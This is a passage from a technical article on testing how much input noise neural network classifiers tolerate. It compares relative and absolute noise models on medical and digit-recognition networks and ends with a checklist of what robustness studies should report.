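| Probability of noise | Breast cancer, σ | Breast cancer, matched | MNIST, σ | MNIST, matched |
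|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For breast cancer, the four tests gave very different results, but they agree almost perfectly once the noise has the same average square. For MNIST, matching the average square reduces the difference from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5. The remaining difference shows that the digit network tolerates the same total noise better when it falls on fewer pixels. Matching the average square is therefore a good first correction, but it does not account for how the noise is spread across pixels.

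If the inputs have different units, the tester should divide each feature by its standard deviation (SD) before matching absolute noise to relative noise. Otherwise the input with the largest numbers dominates the average. For a heart patient with average values, relative noise of 10 per cent disturbs the four continuous features by 0.60, 0.75, 0.48 and 0.09 SDs. The root mean square of these is 0.54, so a fair absolute test would use noise of 0.54 SDs on every feature.

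The same conversion turns the linear network's relative tolerance of 5.2 per cent into 0.28 SDs, compared with its absolute tolerance of 0.25 SDs. The two tests therefore give nearly the same figure for how much noise this network withstands for this patient, even though they identified different inputs as the most sensitive.

Matching the noise levels would also have made the side-by-side experiment on the leukaemia network fairer. For each percentage, Naseer and colleagues could have computed the average squared noise in the chosen patients' normalised genes and picked the absolute limit that gave the same average.

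### Reporting both tolerances for each sample

A tester can avoid choosing a common noise level by measuring each sample's tolerance twice on the same network, once under relative noise and once under absolute noise. This shows whether the weakest samples are the same in both tests and which samples account for any change in the ranking of two networks. Each set of tolerances forms a robustness distribution like those of Bosman and colleagues, who have so far used only absolute noise.

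Tolerance measurements for 12 digit classifiers, on up to 100 training and 100 test images each, support using the same samples throughout. An image that tolerated a lot of noise in one network generally did so in others, although the link was weaker for test images and there were clear exceptions. A study that happens to choose noise-tolerant images will therefore tend to report high tolerances for any network.

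For 11 of the 12 networks, the tolerances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail, so the mean can be well above the tolerance of a typical sample. Most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples did not follow this pattern, so assuming it for relative noise without checking would be unwise.

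A sample that contains zeros can have an infinite relative tolerance, and one infinite value makes the mean infinite. The median and other quantiles are still usable, as long as the study reports how many samples never failed.

Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a suitable quantile, the robustness margin, which is the largest noise level at which no more than an allowed share of correctly classified samples fail. With an allowed share of 5 per cent, the leukaemia network's margin would be between 11 and 20 per cent, because no patient failed at 11 per cent noise and 3 of 32 failed at 20 per cent. The margin for Naseer's heart network would be below 2 per cent, because 5 of 36 patients failed at 2 per cent noise.

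These test sets are probably too small for a firm comparison. In experiments on image classifiers, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 samples to identify the more robust of two networks reliably. About 100 were enough if they assumed a log-normal distribution. With fewer than 20 samples, the method without that assumption sometimes gave one of two equally robust networks a higher robustness ranking.

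The main obstacle is computing time. Bosman and colleagues ran two checks at once at different noise levels, so that the result of one could make the other unnecessary. Each training image still took about 12 checks and 3.5 hours of processor time on average. If relative noise takes as long, testing 100 images under both models would take about 700 hours of processor time for one small network. For larger networks on colour photographs and traffic signs, many checks ran out of time, leaving wide gaps between the proved tolerances and the known failures. Matched random noise is more practical for those networks, though it does not measure worst-case tolerance.

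### What a study should report

Other researchers can compare or convert a tolerance figure if the study states:

- what the noise level is a share of (the value, SD, range, norm, power or peak), or its unit if it is a fixed amount;
- whether the noise enters before or after normalisation, with the constants for each feature;
- whether the noise is worst-case or random, with its distribution, and whether the result comes from a proof, an attack or random tests;
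- which inputs the noise can change, whether they change independently, and any clipping or rounding;
- the tolerance of every sample, including those that never failed and those the verifier could not decide, as well as the step size of the search;
- the summary statistic, the number of samples and the treatment of samples that the network mislabels without noise;
- where to find the trained network and the raw test samples, so that others can repeat the test under a different noise model.
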